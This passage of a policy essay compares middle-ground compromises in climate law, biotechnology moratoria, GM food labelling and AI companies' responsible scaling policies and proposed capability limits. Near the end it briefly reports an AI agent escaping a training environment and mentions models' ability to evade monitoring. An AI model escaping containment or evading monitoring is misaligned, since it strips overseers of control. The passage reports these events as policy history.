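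In 2021 undercover reporters for Greenpeace filmed an ExxonMobil lobbyist saying that a carbon tax would never happen and that supporting one gave the company a talking point. ExxonMobil disowned the remarks, and the Climate Leadership Council suspended its membership. One lobbyist's remarks don't prove what the other supporters intended, but they do show how little a company can risk by endorsing a policy when nobody expects a vote on it.

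The council's offer was also awkward for both parties, because Republicans would have had to vote for a new tax and Democrats would have had to give up existing regulations. Skocpol had noted that an earlier dividend bill, introduced by senators during the cap-and-trade fight, had no real coalition behind it. The council built an impressive coalition, but hardly any of its members could vote in Congress.

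### From a sit-in to the Inflation Reduction Act

In November 2018 activists from the Sunrise Movement, a youth organization, occupied the office of Nancy Pelosi, who was about to become Speaker of the House, to demand a Green New Deal. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, newly elected to the House, joined them. In February 2019 she and Markey, by then a senator, introduced the Green New Deal as a nonbinding resolution. It called for a ten-year national effort to get all electricity from zero-emission sources, upgrade every building, and guarantee everyone a job, health care and housing, but it included no emissions cap or carbon price.

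The Senate voted 57 to 0 against taking up the Green New Deal, with most Democrats voting "present". But it influenced the presidential candidates. Joe Biden called it a "crucial framework" in his first climate plan, four months after it was introduced. In 2020 he put Ocasio-Cortez and Sunrise's director, Varshini Prakash, on a policy panel, then adopted the panel's goal of carbon-free electricity by 2035.

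NYPAN credits Sunrise with pushing Democrats to unite behind Build Back Better, a spending bill with about $555 billion for climate and clean energy. Only one House Democrat voted against it in November 2021, whereas 44 had opposed the 2009 climate bill. The movement deserves some credit for that change, but Republicans had since taken many of those 44 Democrats' seats, so the party would have been more united even without Sunrise.

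Democrats held exactly half the Senate. They used *reconciliation*, a procedure that lets a simple majority pass taxes and spending, so they needed all of their own senators. The pivotal vote was Joe Manchin of West Virginia, a coal state. In October 2021 he ruled out a program that would have paid utilities to add clean power and fined those that added too little. In December he rejected the whole bill. In July 2022 he agreed to a smaller bill, the Inflation Reduction Act, with about $370 billion for energy and climate.

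In exchange, Manchin got guaranteed sales of oil and gas leases. The Act also barred new offshore wind leases unless the government had offered large areas for drilling within the previous year. It limited tax credits for electric cars to buyers below a certain income and cars that met rules about where their parts came from. Party leaders also promised him a separate bill to speed up permits for energy projects. That bill failed, but in 2023 Congress approved a gas pipeline he wanted in West Virginia.

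| Demand | Green New Deal, 2019 | House bill, 2021 | Inflation Reduction Act, 2022 | After the 2025 law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean electricity | All power from zero-emission sources | Tax credits | Tax credits | Early end for new wind and solar; longer for other sources |
| Electric cars | Public investment in clean vehicles | Credit of up to $12,500, with a bonus for union-made cars | Up to $7,500, with no union bonus | Ended September 30, 2025 |
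| Buildings | Upgrade all of them | Tax credits and rebates | Tax credits and rebates | Main tax credits ended by mid-2026 |
| Jobs | A guaranteed job for everyone | A Civilian Climate Corps | No corps; larger credits for companies that pay standard wages | Wage rules remain |
| Charge for leaked methane | None | Included | Included, with exemptions | Postponed to 2034 |

Public money for clean technology survived, but the job guarantee and any duty to generate clean power disappeared. Manchin was one reason. Another was that reconciliation doesn't allow ordinary regulation, so Democrats couldn't have put a simple clean-power mandate in the bill even if he had wanted one.

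### What Congress took back

President Trump signed the partial repeal on July 4, 2025. American Action Forum's *Evaluating the OBBBA's Energy Provisions* reports an estimate that the law's energy provisions will raise about $499 billion over ten years. That is more than the climate money Congress thought it was approving in 2022, because most of the credits had no overall limit and later forecasts of how much people and companies would claim were much higher.

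Consumers lost the most from the tax credit repeal. Ending three credits for electric vehicles saves the federal government about $190 billion by 2034, according to the second part of the Congressional Research Service's *IRA Tax Credit Repeal in the FY2025 Reconciliation Law* (2025). Congress also ended the credits for home solar panels and efficient heating. New wind and solar plants can get the main electricity credits only if construction began before July 5, 2026, or if they start producing power before 2028.

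Industry did better. Congress kept the credit for existing nuclear plants and made the carbon-capture credit more generous for companies that reuse the captured carbon dioxide. It also extended the credit for factories making clean energy parts to metallurgical coal, which steelmakers use. Figures in the first part of the Congressional Research Service analysis suggest that this manufacturing credit and the electricity credits lost roughly half their value, although the figures come from two estimates with different methods.

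Supporters had hoped the Act would be hard to reverse because much of the investment was going to Republican districts. In 2024, 18 House Republicans asked their leaders not to repeal all the credits. That pressure may help explain why some industries kept their credits, but only two House Republicans voted against the final bill in 2025.

The way the Act passed also made it easier to undo. Democrats had used reconciliation in 2022 because they didn't have sixty votes in the Senate, and Republicans used the same procedure to cut the credits. Republicans would probably have needed sixty votes to abolish a cap on emissions. Winning over the Republicans whom USCAP courted would have provided the votes to pass the cap and given it some protection from later Congresses.

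### Why two cases can't settle it

The 2009 bill and the 2022 Act differed in too many ways for their outcomes to show that the movement succeeded where the insiders failed. The 2009 bill would have raised the price of energy, while the 2022 Act paid people to buy cleaner technology. The 2009 bill also needed sixty senators rather than fifty. Solar panels, wind turbines and batteries became much cheaper between the two. Any of these differences might explain the result without the Sunrise Movement. The 2022 Act also depended on private talks between Manchin and the Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, so it wasn't a victory for outside pressure alone.

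Measuring Sunrise's effect would require knowing what the same fifty Democratic senators would have passed without it. Biden would probably have proposed substantial clean-energy spending anyway. The movement may have made his first proposal larger, but Manchin decided how much of it passed, and he had little to fear from young activists because his state had voted overwhelmingly for Trump.

A smaller law also counts against a simple verdict. In December 2020, Congress ordered an 85 percent cut over 15 years in hydrofluorocarbons, powerful greenhouse gases used in refrigerators and air conditioners. Manufacturers and environmental groups had lobbied for the law together, senators from both parties sponsored it, and Trump signed it. No mass movement had demanded it. So insider bargaining could still produce a climate law a decade after USCAP failed, even though the Republican Party had become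 more conservative. But the manufacturers already had substitutes to sell, so they stood to gain from a national limit, while coal companies had nothing comparable to gain from cap and trade.

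## Biotechnology moratoria, the 14-day rule and food labels

The 2023 letter asking AI labs to pause pointed out that society had already held back other risky technologies, including the editing of genes that children inherit. Biologists have argued over such limits since the 1970s. In four of these disputes, somebody proposed a position between a ban and free use. Two of the resulting compromises governed research for years. A third replaced a strong state law on food labels with a weaker national one, and the fourth failed to prevent the experiment it was aimed at.

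### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it in bacteria. In July 1974, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, which asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment until somebody had assessed the hazards. One type would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would insert DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer, into DNA that copies itself. As far as anyone knows, researchers put off both types of experiment as asked.

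The moratorium ended after a four-day conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, now opposed restrictions. Science for the People, an activist group, wanted the moratorium to continue until the public had a say. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975), which the National Academy of Sciences' executive committee approved that May, let most work resume under safeguards that grew stricter with the estimated risk, but scientists would still put off the most dangerous experiments.

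The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of American biology, turned this into detailed guidelines in June 1976. Laboratories ranged from P1, an ordinary room, to P4, a sealed one with airlocks. Riskier experiments also needed weakened bacteria. For one grade of these bacteria, no more than one in 100 million could survive outside the laboratory. The guidelines were a middle position between a ban and no rules, but their strictness varied by experiment. Some experiments remained forbidden, while others needed little more than good laboratory habits.

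NIH could withdraw a scientist's grants for breaking the rules. It had no such power over private companies, which mostly followed the guidelines voluntarily. NIH began relaxing the guidelines in 1979, after tests found less danger than people had feared. In one test, bacteria carrying the DNA of a mouse virus were far less infectious than the virus itself. A demand ledger would record the 1976 safeguards as weakened, although new evidence gave a good reason to weaken them. The historian Susan Wright has argued that commercial competition also drove the change.

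Critics objected more to what the scientists had left out. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues' *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference* gave the meeting two purposes: reviewing scientific progress and discussing "potential biohazards". The agenda did not include biological weapons or the genetic alteration of human beings. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that scientists alone had imposed and lifted the moratorium. Berg later answered that there had been little time and that the omitted uses were too speculative to discuss.

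Berg had a point, since the conference could hardly have settled the ethics of altering humans as well in four days. But a doctor soon attempted one of the speculative uses. In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, tried to treat two patients abroad with recombinant DNA without his university's approval. NIH withdrew some of his funding.

Local governments could also go further than NIH. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, halted the riskier experiments for several months. On the advice of a panel of ordinary residents, it then let them resume under somewhat stricter rules, which also applied to companies. Congress considered national laws in 1977 and 1978, some of which would have overridden such local rules, but passed none. People who had no influence at Asilomar could therefore still influence the rules through their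 local government.

### Fourteen days

The first baby conceived by in vitro fertilization was born in Britain in 1978. Doctors could now create human embryos outside the body, but no British law covered research on them. In 1982 the government asked a committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock to propose a law.

Three of the committee's sixteen members opposed all research on embryos. In their evidence to the committee, the British Medical Association suggested a limit of 14 days, and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists suggested 17, when the nervous system starts to form. In its 1984 report, the committee chose 14 days, just before the *primitive streak* usually appears. This is a line of cells that marks the future body's axis, and after it forms an embryo can no longer split into twins.

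According to BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research* (2026), Warnock admitted that a different number of days might have worked as well. But she wanted a limit that inspectors could check from a laboratory's records, and she said that "everyone can count up to 14".

The 14-day limit helped win over Parliament. It let scientists tell doubtful members exactly when an experiment had to stop. In 1985 the House of Commons voted 238 to 66 for a bill to ban embryo research, but the bill's opponents then used up the time available for debate. In 1990 the Commons voted 364 to 193 to allow research under Warnock's scheme. Scientists had campaigned hard during those five years, so the limit wasn't the only cause of the change.

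The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act of 1990 created the HFEA to license each embryo research project. The HFEA says embryos can be grown for research for up to 14 days or until the primitive streak appears, whichever comes first. Anyone who breaks this limit can face up to ten years in prison. Opponents of embryo research had wanted a ban and instead got an enforceable limit where there had been none.

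The 14-day limit probably lasted so long partly because it barely restricted what scientists could do. Nobody in 1984 could keep an embryo alive in a dish for more than a few days. In 2016 two teams reported that they had grown embryos for 12 or 13 days and stopped because of the rule. Calls to change it soon followed.

Bristows' *Human embryo research* describes the Health Council of the Netherlands' 2023 recommendation to extend the Dutch limit to 28 days. The HFEA recommended the same for Britain in 2024, according to BioNews' *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days*. In December 2026 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent British body, proposed 30 days. Supporters of a longer limit want to study the stages at which some miscarriages and heart defects begin.

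In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to report from an independent ethics body*, the ethicist Anna Smajdor asks whether the 14-day rule was ever a moral constraint. She suggests that it may only have signaled to the public that some things were off limits, at a time when scientists couldn't do them anyway. She adds that the scientists promising medical benefits from an extension would themselves gain from it. Norah Fogarty, a biologist at King's College London, replies in effect that the limit is a question for society, and points to the 110 members of the public who took part in a citizens' summit for the Nuffield report.

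Smajdor's history is hard to dispute, but the rule has restrained research somewhat since 2016. British scientists have stopped at day 14 when they could probably have gone further, and the HFEA's recommendation had not changed the law two years later. Parliament will have to vote openly on any new limit. Someone who opposed all embryo research in 1984 could fairly call an extension the slippery slope they had predicted, although it would have taken more than forty years.

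### What Vermont won and Congress took

In May 2014 Vermont passed a law requiring labels on food made from genetically modified (GM) crops. Most scientific bodies consider the GM foods on sale as safe as other foods, but campaigners argued that shoppers had a right to know which foods were GM. From July 1, 2016, packages of GM food sold in Vermont had to carry words such as "produced with genetic engineering".

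Vermont's GMO labeling law left national food companies with an awkward choice between printing separate packages for one small state and labeling everywhere. In March 2016 General Mills said it would label everywhere. Other companies wanted Congress to override Vermont's law. The House had passed a bill for voluntary labels, but it stalled in the Senate, as PBS's *Compromise for GMO food labeling rules struck in Senate* reported. Debbie Stabenow, the senior Democrat on the agriculture committee, opposed the bill.

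In June she reached a deal with the committee's Republican chairman, Pat Roberts. Companies would have to disclose GM ingredients nationwide, but they could use a code that shoppers scan with a phone. Vermont's law would lapse. The Grocery Manufacturers Association, which had lobbied for electronic labels, called the deal the "commonsense solution", according to GMWatch's *Is the Senate about to put a halt to GMO labelling*.

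KQED's *Senators Reach Deal on National GMO Labeling Bill* reported that Senator Bernie Sanders opposed the deal because it was too weak, while the American Farm Bureau Federation opposed it because it wanted voluntary labels. The Farm Bureau later went to court to defend the resulting rules, while campaigners for labels were suing to overturn parts of them. This suggests that complaints from both sides, which people often take as a sign of a fair compromise, can be misleading.

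The deal also split the campaigners. The Organic Trade Association supported it after gaining a clause that lets certified organic food carry a non-GMO label, according to Agri-Pulse's *Roberts, Stabenow reach deal on GMO labeling*. KQED's *Congress Just Passed a GMO Labeling Bill* reported that some of the association's former allies called the compromise a "betrayal". The Senate passed the bill 63 to 30 on July 7, a week after Vermont's law took effect.

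| Demand | Vermont's law, 2014 | Federal law, 2016 | Department of Agriculture's rule, 2018 | After court rulings to August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory disclosure | In Vermont | Nationwide | Compulsory from 2022 | Kept |
| Words on the package | Required | Company chooses words, a symbol or a code | Text messages added as a fourth choice | Rules on codes and text messages void by January 2028 |
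| Familiar wording | "Genetic engineering" | "Bioengineered", or a similar term the department picks | Only "bioengineered" counts | Upheld |
| Highly refined ingredients | Covered | Left unclear | Exempt if tests find no modified DNA | Exemption unlawful, but a new one is possible |
| States free to set their own label rules | Yes | No | No | No |

Congress had doubts about the codes and ordered a study. The study found that shoppers would not have adequate access to the information. In that case, the law required the Department of Agriculture to provide "additional and comparable options". The department kept the codes as they were and let companies choose text messages instead. A judge ruled in 2022 that this was unlawful but left the rules in force to avoid disrupting the food industry. In *Natural Grocers v. Rollins* (2025), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ordered him to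 strike them down. The law still lists codes as an option, so they will probably return alongside a more accessible option.

The dispute over refined foods was about oils, sugar and syrups, which lose most of their DNA in processing. The Center for Food Safety, whose lawyers brought the case, says in *Federal Court Sides with the Public's Right to Know* (2026) that such foods account for about 70 percent of GM ingredients. The department had exempted them if the DNA was undetectable. The appeals court objected that some tests detect smaller traces than others, so failing to find DNA doesn't prove that a food contains none.

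That victory may not last. The court said the department could set a threshold for modified material below which food needs no label. In its court papers the government called its mistake "minor" and said it could readopt the same rule on a different legal basis, according to Wiley Rein's *USDA Bioengineered Food Disclosure Rulemaking Timeline Takes Shape* (2026).

The override of state law also covered more food than the federal disclosure requirement that replaced it. Companies must disclose "bioengineered" food, which the law defines by one family of lab techniques. But states may not require labels on any "genetically engineered" food, which the department reads as a wider category. If some gene-edited food falls outside the federal definition, federal rules won't require a label on it, and states won't be allowed to require one either.

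Enforcement is weak as well. The department can audit a company's records, but it can't recall unlabeled food, and the law sets no federal fines.

Campaigners might have done better to refuse the deal. Without a federal law, Vermont's law would have stayed in force, and companies were already labeling nationally because of it. In March 2016 a bill for voluntary labels had won only 48 of the 60 votes it needed to advance in the Senate, so Stabenow and the Democrats who followed her were pivotal. But the industry was challenging Vermont's law in court, and a national law reached further. Gary Hirshberg, who chaired the campaign group Just Label It, disliked the codes but accepted that the compromise would cover more products than Vermont's law, according to the Genetic Literacy Project's *Bipartisan Senate GMO labeling agreement under attack from activists*.

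Vermont's law changed national policy, since Congress would hardly have required disclosure without it. But the compromise also barred states from going further, which took away the source of the campaigners' influence.

### Editing genes that children inherit

CRISPR, a technique for cutting DNA at a chosen point, made it practical to edit an embryo's genes in a way that later generations would inherit. In December 2015 an international summit in Washington declared that it would be irresponsible to use such edits in a pregnancy "unless and until" the technique was safe and effective enough and there was "broad societal consensus" that the particular use was appropriate. David Baltimore, one of Asilomar's organizers, chaired the summit.

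These conditions sounded strict, but the summit didn't say who would decide whether anyone had met them. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui revealed the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. Scientists condemned him almost unanimously, because there were safer ways to protect the children from infection. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison for practicing medicine illegally.

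In March 2019 eighteen scientists and ethicists from seven countries called in *Nature* for a moratorium on such pregnancies. Every country would forbid them for a fixed period, perhaps five years. After that, a country could allow a particular use if it gave public notice, weighed the arguments openly and found broad agreement among its own people. Paul Berg, who had led the 1974 moratorium, signed the proposal, but Baltimore opposed it.

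Baltimore thought the word "moratorium" implied rigid rules that would be hard to change as the science improved. Jennifer Doudna, one of CRISPR's inventors, preferred strict regulation and worried that a moratorium could last indefinitely without offering a path to responsible use. The proposal's fixed period and its procedure for ending the ban were meant to address both concerns. Another objection was that a moratorium without an enforcer wouldn't have stopped He Jiankui. That may be true, but the 2015 wording had no enforcer either.

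National laws have done more than either wording. The British Act that contains the 14-day rule also forbids placing a genetically edited embryo in a woman. In the United States, Congress has used its annual spending laws since 2015 to stop the Food and Drug Administration from considering any application to try it. This works as a ban only while Congress keeps renewing it.

The word "moratorium" has since become more respectable. In May 2025 three organizations representing gene and cell therapy researchers and companies called for a ten-year moratorium. But that year at least two American start-ups, Manhattan Genomics and Preventive, were openly working toward editing embryos, though both planned to begin with laboratory research. By 2026 scientists still had no binding worldwide agreement on embryo editing.

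### Why some compromises held

| Compromise | What people could check | Who enforced it | Stricter rules elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA guidelines | The laboratory and bacteria each experiment needed | NIH, by withdrawing grants | Allowed, as in Cambridge |
| 14-day rule | Days and the primitive streak | A licensing authority, backed by prison | Other countries can ban the research |
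| GM food labels | Whether a food had a label, but not clearly whether it needed one | Department of Agriculture, without recalls or fines | Overridden within the United States |
| 2015 genome-editing statement | Very little | Nobody | National bans unaffected |

A limit that people can check makes it harder for either side to reinterpret a compromise afterward. A scientist can't argue that a 15-day-old embryo is within the 14-day limit, whereas the Department of Agriculture and its critics spent years in court over what "contain" meant in the food-labeling law. Laws that define frontier models by computing power have the same advantage, but their thresholds may also need updating when the technology changes.

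Enforcement is useful only when there is a rule to enforce. Fines from the Department of Agriculture would not have helped shoppers who couldn't use the codes, because the department's own rules permitted the codes. NIH had no criminal penalties, but most university biologists depended on its money.

Letting state and local governments set stricter rules protects people who think a national compromise is too weak. Cambridge, for example, could add to the NIH guidelines without persuading Congress. Food campaigners lost that option in 2016, when Congress overrode state labeling laws, and AI safety campaigners could lose it too if Congress overrides state AI laws. The food campaigners then had to rely on lawsuits, which will have taken until 2028 to win back part of what Vermont required in 2016.

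## AI companies' safety policies as a middle between pausing and racing

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called for a six-month pause that outsiders could verify, during which labs and independent experts would write shared safety rules. It said governments should impose the pause if labs didn't stop quickly. No leading AI company agreed to the pause that year, whereas biologists in 1974 postponed the experiments that Berg and his colleagues had asked them to put off.

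The pause that the Future of Life Institute called for was narrower than many people assumed. In its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute explained that existing products and most AI research could continue. But it never settled how to determine which systems the pause covered. The letter referred to systems "more powerful" than GPT-4, while the FAQs referred to "larger" ones. A smaller model can be more powerful than a larger one, and OpenAI had not published GPT-4's size.

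### A pause with conditions

Anthropic published an alternative that September, just as the proposed six-month pause would have been ending. The general design came from ARC Evals (now METR), a nonprofit that tests AI models. *ARC Evals responsible scaling practices* proposed that each company state how capable a model it could handle safely with its current protections, and when it would become too dangerous to continue without better ones.

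Under Anthropic's version, staff test each new model for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. A model that crosses a threshold needs stricter safeguards against misuse and against theft of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. If the safeguards aren't ready, the company has to stop. Anthropic worded this last step rather mildly. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original text, in which the safety levels "implicitly" required the company to "temporarily pause training". The research organization GovAI still counts it as a commitment to pause in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

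Holden Karnofsky, then at Open Philanthropy, spent months trying to get companies to adopt such policies. In *We're Not Ready* (2023), he wrote that if it were up to him, the world would pause. It wasn't up to him, and he was less sure about a pause that only some developers observed. He called the policies a "robustly good compromise" with people whose views differed from his. (He also disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her.)

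One reader objected that Karnofsky was compromising only with people less worried than he was. By the same method, a supporter of a worldwide cap on computing power could count only the people more pessimistic than he is and call the cap a compromise with everyone who disagrees.

Evan Hubinger, who worked at Anthropic and had helped draft its responsible scaling policy (RSP), made a bolder claim in the title of *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023). He welcomed pause campaigns because they built public support for regulation, but thought they had no coherent policy to offer. An RSP sets one condition for stopping development and another for resuming it. Hubinger did not think company policies were enough alone, and said he wanted to make campaigners' demands more concrete, not to silence them.

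Paul Christiano, who founded ARC Evals' parent organization, took a similar view in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*. He thought even Anthropic's early policy made a pause more likely if safeguards fell behind, but he didn't consider voluntary policies a substitute for regulation.

In *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* (2023), Simeon Campos criticized the whole design of these policies and argued that companies would do better to start from existing risk management methods. He also objected to the name. If a company can't rule out a 1 percent chance of extinction, he wrote, "catastrophic scaling" might be more accurate than "responsible scaling". He suggested "Voluntary Safety Commitments", which would make it clear to lawmakers that nobody could enforce them.

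Other critics objected that Anthropic's policy hadn't yet defined the safeguards for the most dangerous models. A participant in *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?* called it "basically an RSP IOU on the most important questions" for this reason. Some campaigners for a pause complained that their colleagues loudly endorsed these policies but kept quiet about their belief that development should stop. Soares later made the same complaint about SB 1047.

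Supporters of these policies also expected pragmatists who thought a pause premature in 2023 to back strong regulation once tests showed that a model was dangerous. A model crossing a company's threshold would be the evidence, and by stopping at that point, the company would give governments time to act on it.

### From Seoul to February 2026

Governments soon adopted the idea in voluntary form. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Anthropic, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a safety framework and to define the risks it would consider intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risk below its own threshold. Most of the industry had now declared a policy of pausing under certain conditions, though each company chose its own conditions.

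The quality of the policies varied a great deal. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to xAI and Mistral, which had both signed in Seoul, and to the Chinese company DeepSeek. The institute campaigns for much stricter rules, and Mistral told Axios that the index penalizes companies whose models anyone can download (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026).

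On February 24, 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral promise to pause. Anthropic (2026) explained the decision in a review of what the policy had achieved. By its account, the policy had pushed staff to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and California, New York and the European Union had begun to require developers to publish theirs.

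Anthropic gave three reasons for the change:

- Its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But the tests didn't show that the risk was high either, and by the time a longer laboratory trial ended, more powerful models were available.
- Governments had moved slowly and had come to care more about competitiveness than safety.
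- The strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve. The research organization RAND had judged that protecting a model's weights from the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

Anthropic separated what it would do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. It could instead have defined the missing safeguards so loosely that it was sure to meet them, but it thought this would betray the policy's intent. It now publishes safety goals, grades its own progress toward them, and issues a risk report every three to six months, which outside experts must review in certain circumstances. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who told TIME more bluntly that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead."

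Competition explains the decision better than ambiguity does. When Anthropic wasn't sure whether a model had crossed a threshold, it had applied the stricter safeguards anyway, and it could have kept doing so. The promise became hard to keep because Anthropic might need safeguards it couldn't build, which was the situation the promise was meant for. Still, a company that stops alone may only hand the lead to a less careful one, a worry Karnofsky had about partial pauses in 2023.

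Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders concluded Anthropic had broken its word, and that some of them now considered every lab's safety commitments worthless. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* described a "vicious cycle" in which looser commitments speed up development, and faster development gives companies a reason to loosen their commitments further. Anthropic had hoped for the reverse, a "race to the top" in which companies compete to be safer.

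### What survived of the pause

| Demand in the 2023 letter | Safety frameworks, 2023–24 | Anthropic's policy from February 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop training for at least six months | Stop only if safeguards fall behind | Delay only if Anthropic has a clear lead and sees a serious risk of catastrophe | Dropped, then its replacement weakened |
| All leading labs stop together | Each company sets its own conditions | Recommendations for the industry | Dropped |
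| Outsiders can verify the pause | Companies largely judge their own compliance | Public risk reports, with outside review in some cases | Weakened |
| Shared safety rules with independent audits | Similar frameworks, but no common audit | Similar frameworks, but no common audit | Weakened |
| Government moratorium if labs refuse | None | None | Dropped |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has its clause about delaying in an appendix on competitors. The clause depends on Anthropic's own judgment of its lead and of the risk. The company can rewrite the policy at any time, and it issued four more versions by July 8.

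No leading company had agreed to the original pause, so Karnofsky and Hubinger weren't trading away something campaigners could otherwise have had, and it would be unfair to blame the frameworks for its loss. Their compromise added a promise to stop, which no company had made before, and changed what companies publish. The publishing part became law in some places, which made it harder to reverse. No law required companies to keep the promise to stop, and the first company to make it withdrew it after two and a half years.

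The prediction about pragmatists looked wrong at first, since Anthropic admits that its thresholds mostly failed to create the consensus it had hoped for. Yet within four months Amodei was asking for mandatory tests and a government power to block releases, as supporters of frameworks had predicted a pragmatist eventually would. He credited Washington's new openness largely to the models' abilities, so those abilities, rather than a company's threshold, may have persuaded the pragmatists.

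### "Not a safe AI company"

By September, Amodei (2026) had become convinced, as he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that investing in safety was no longer enough and that companies had to slow down. He still defended Anthropic's decision to seek "a middle way" between refusing to build AI and building it recklessly. Murphy (2026), in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*, reported that two of his main rivals supported the call. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that the race was dangerous but asked why the industry should police itself, especially on the advice of the man whose company was winning.

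On November 18, shortly before Anthropic was due to go public, the Center for AI Safety organized a statement against the company. *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses Anthropic of racing to build AI that improves itself while warning that such AI could escape human control. It also accuses the company of using "safety branding" to court investors and the public while it weakened its pledges and lobbied for self-serving regulation. It concludes that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company". The Future of Life Institute, which had published the pause letter, made the same attack in *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026).

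The signatories are an unusual mix. They include Soares, the climate campaigner Bill McKibben, and Guillaume Verdon, better known as Beff Jezos, who wants AI development to go faster. Constantin (2026), in *'Not a safe AI company'*, also names Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face, which hosts freely downloadable models. They could all sign because signing didn't commit them to any particular law or limit. The statement blurs the disagreements among Anthropic's critics much as ControlAI's campaign statement blurred those among British lawmakers.

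The statement's charge that Anthropic "quietly weakened" its pledges is partly wrong, because the company announced the largest change on its own website and gave its reasons. The charge of racing is harder to answer. Amodei's defense, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), is that several organizations can already build powerful AI, so the danger depends greatly on how carefully each one trains its models, tests them and looks inside them. He wrote that it also depends on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back when something looks wrong. He set out principles for a law and listed steps Anthropic had already taken toward them voluntarily.

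If Amodei is right, a careful company at the frontier does more good than one that quits. But it has to behave differently from its rivals when caution puts it at a disadvantage, and in February Anthropic gave up its clearest promise to do so.

### OpenAI's limits

On November 30 OpenAI proposed another position between stopping and racing. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" but wanted limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve, and a lab would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports their argument that rules must be shared so that cautious labs don't fall behind, which is the problem Anthropic had cited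 in February.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested a measure a week earlier, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. *Perplexity* measures how well a model predicts text. If *p*₁ to *p*ₙ are the probabilities the model gave to the *n* words that actually came next, then

loss = −(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*, and perplexity = *e*^loss

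Suppose the model gave three words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The loss is about 1.39 and the perplexity is 4, as if the model were choosing each time among four equally likely words. (Real models predict fragments of words, but the calculation is the same.) A better model has a lower perplexity. Pachocki published OpenAI's figures going back to GPT-3.5. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the openness and the measure, though only as one of several.

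Anthropic replied on December 4 with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). In it, Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, published Anthropic's loss curve, offered to work on shared measures, and explained why loss alone would make a poor limit. Companies first train a model on text and then use *reinforcement learning*, which rewards it for solving problems. Pachocki's measure covers only the first stage.

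The Chinese news report *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026) gives Kaplan's figures on models' loss and ability. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but o1 scored 142.5 on a broad index of ability and GPT-4o scored 127. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Kaplan added that a company could change its training to make its loss look worse without making the model weaker. A limit might also push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which he considers the riskier stage. Anthropic has evidence that flaws in its reinforcement learning tasks contributed to some recent incidents.

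Kaplan would also track a finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. These measures relate more directly to the danger but are harder to reduce to one number. Warnock chose a 14-day limit for embryo research partly because anyone could count the days. Perplexity has some of the same advantage, because an inspector could run every lab's model on the same secret text before reinforcement learning begins and compare the results.

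As of early December, though, OpenAI had named a measure without saying where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a lab that crossed it. OpenAI does say it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost". This pause was closer to what the signatories of the 2023 letter wanted than most of what followed the letter, but it happened because an AI agent escaped from a training environment, not because of an agreed limit.

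Even an exact limit on perplexity would determine only when a lab must stop, not when it could start again. Under Pachocki's plan, a lab could restart only once it had become good enough at understanding and monitoring its models, and nobody has yet defined how good that is. After more than two years of work on the tests, Anthropic couldn't tell whether its models had crossed its own biological threshold. A lab losing money while it waits would have a strong incentive to decide that its monitoring is good enough.

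## AI laws in California, New York and Illinois

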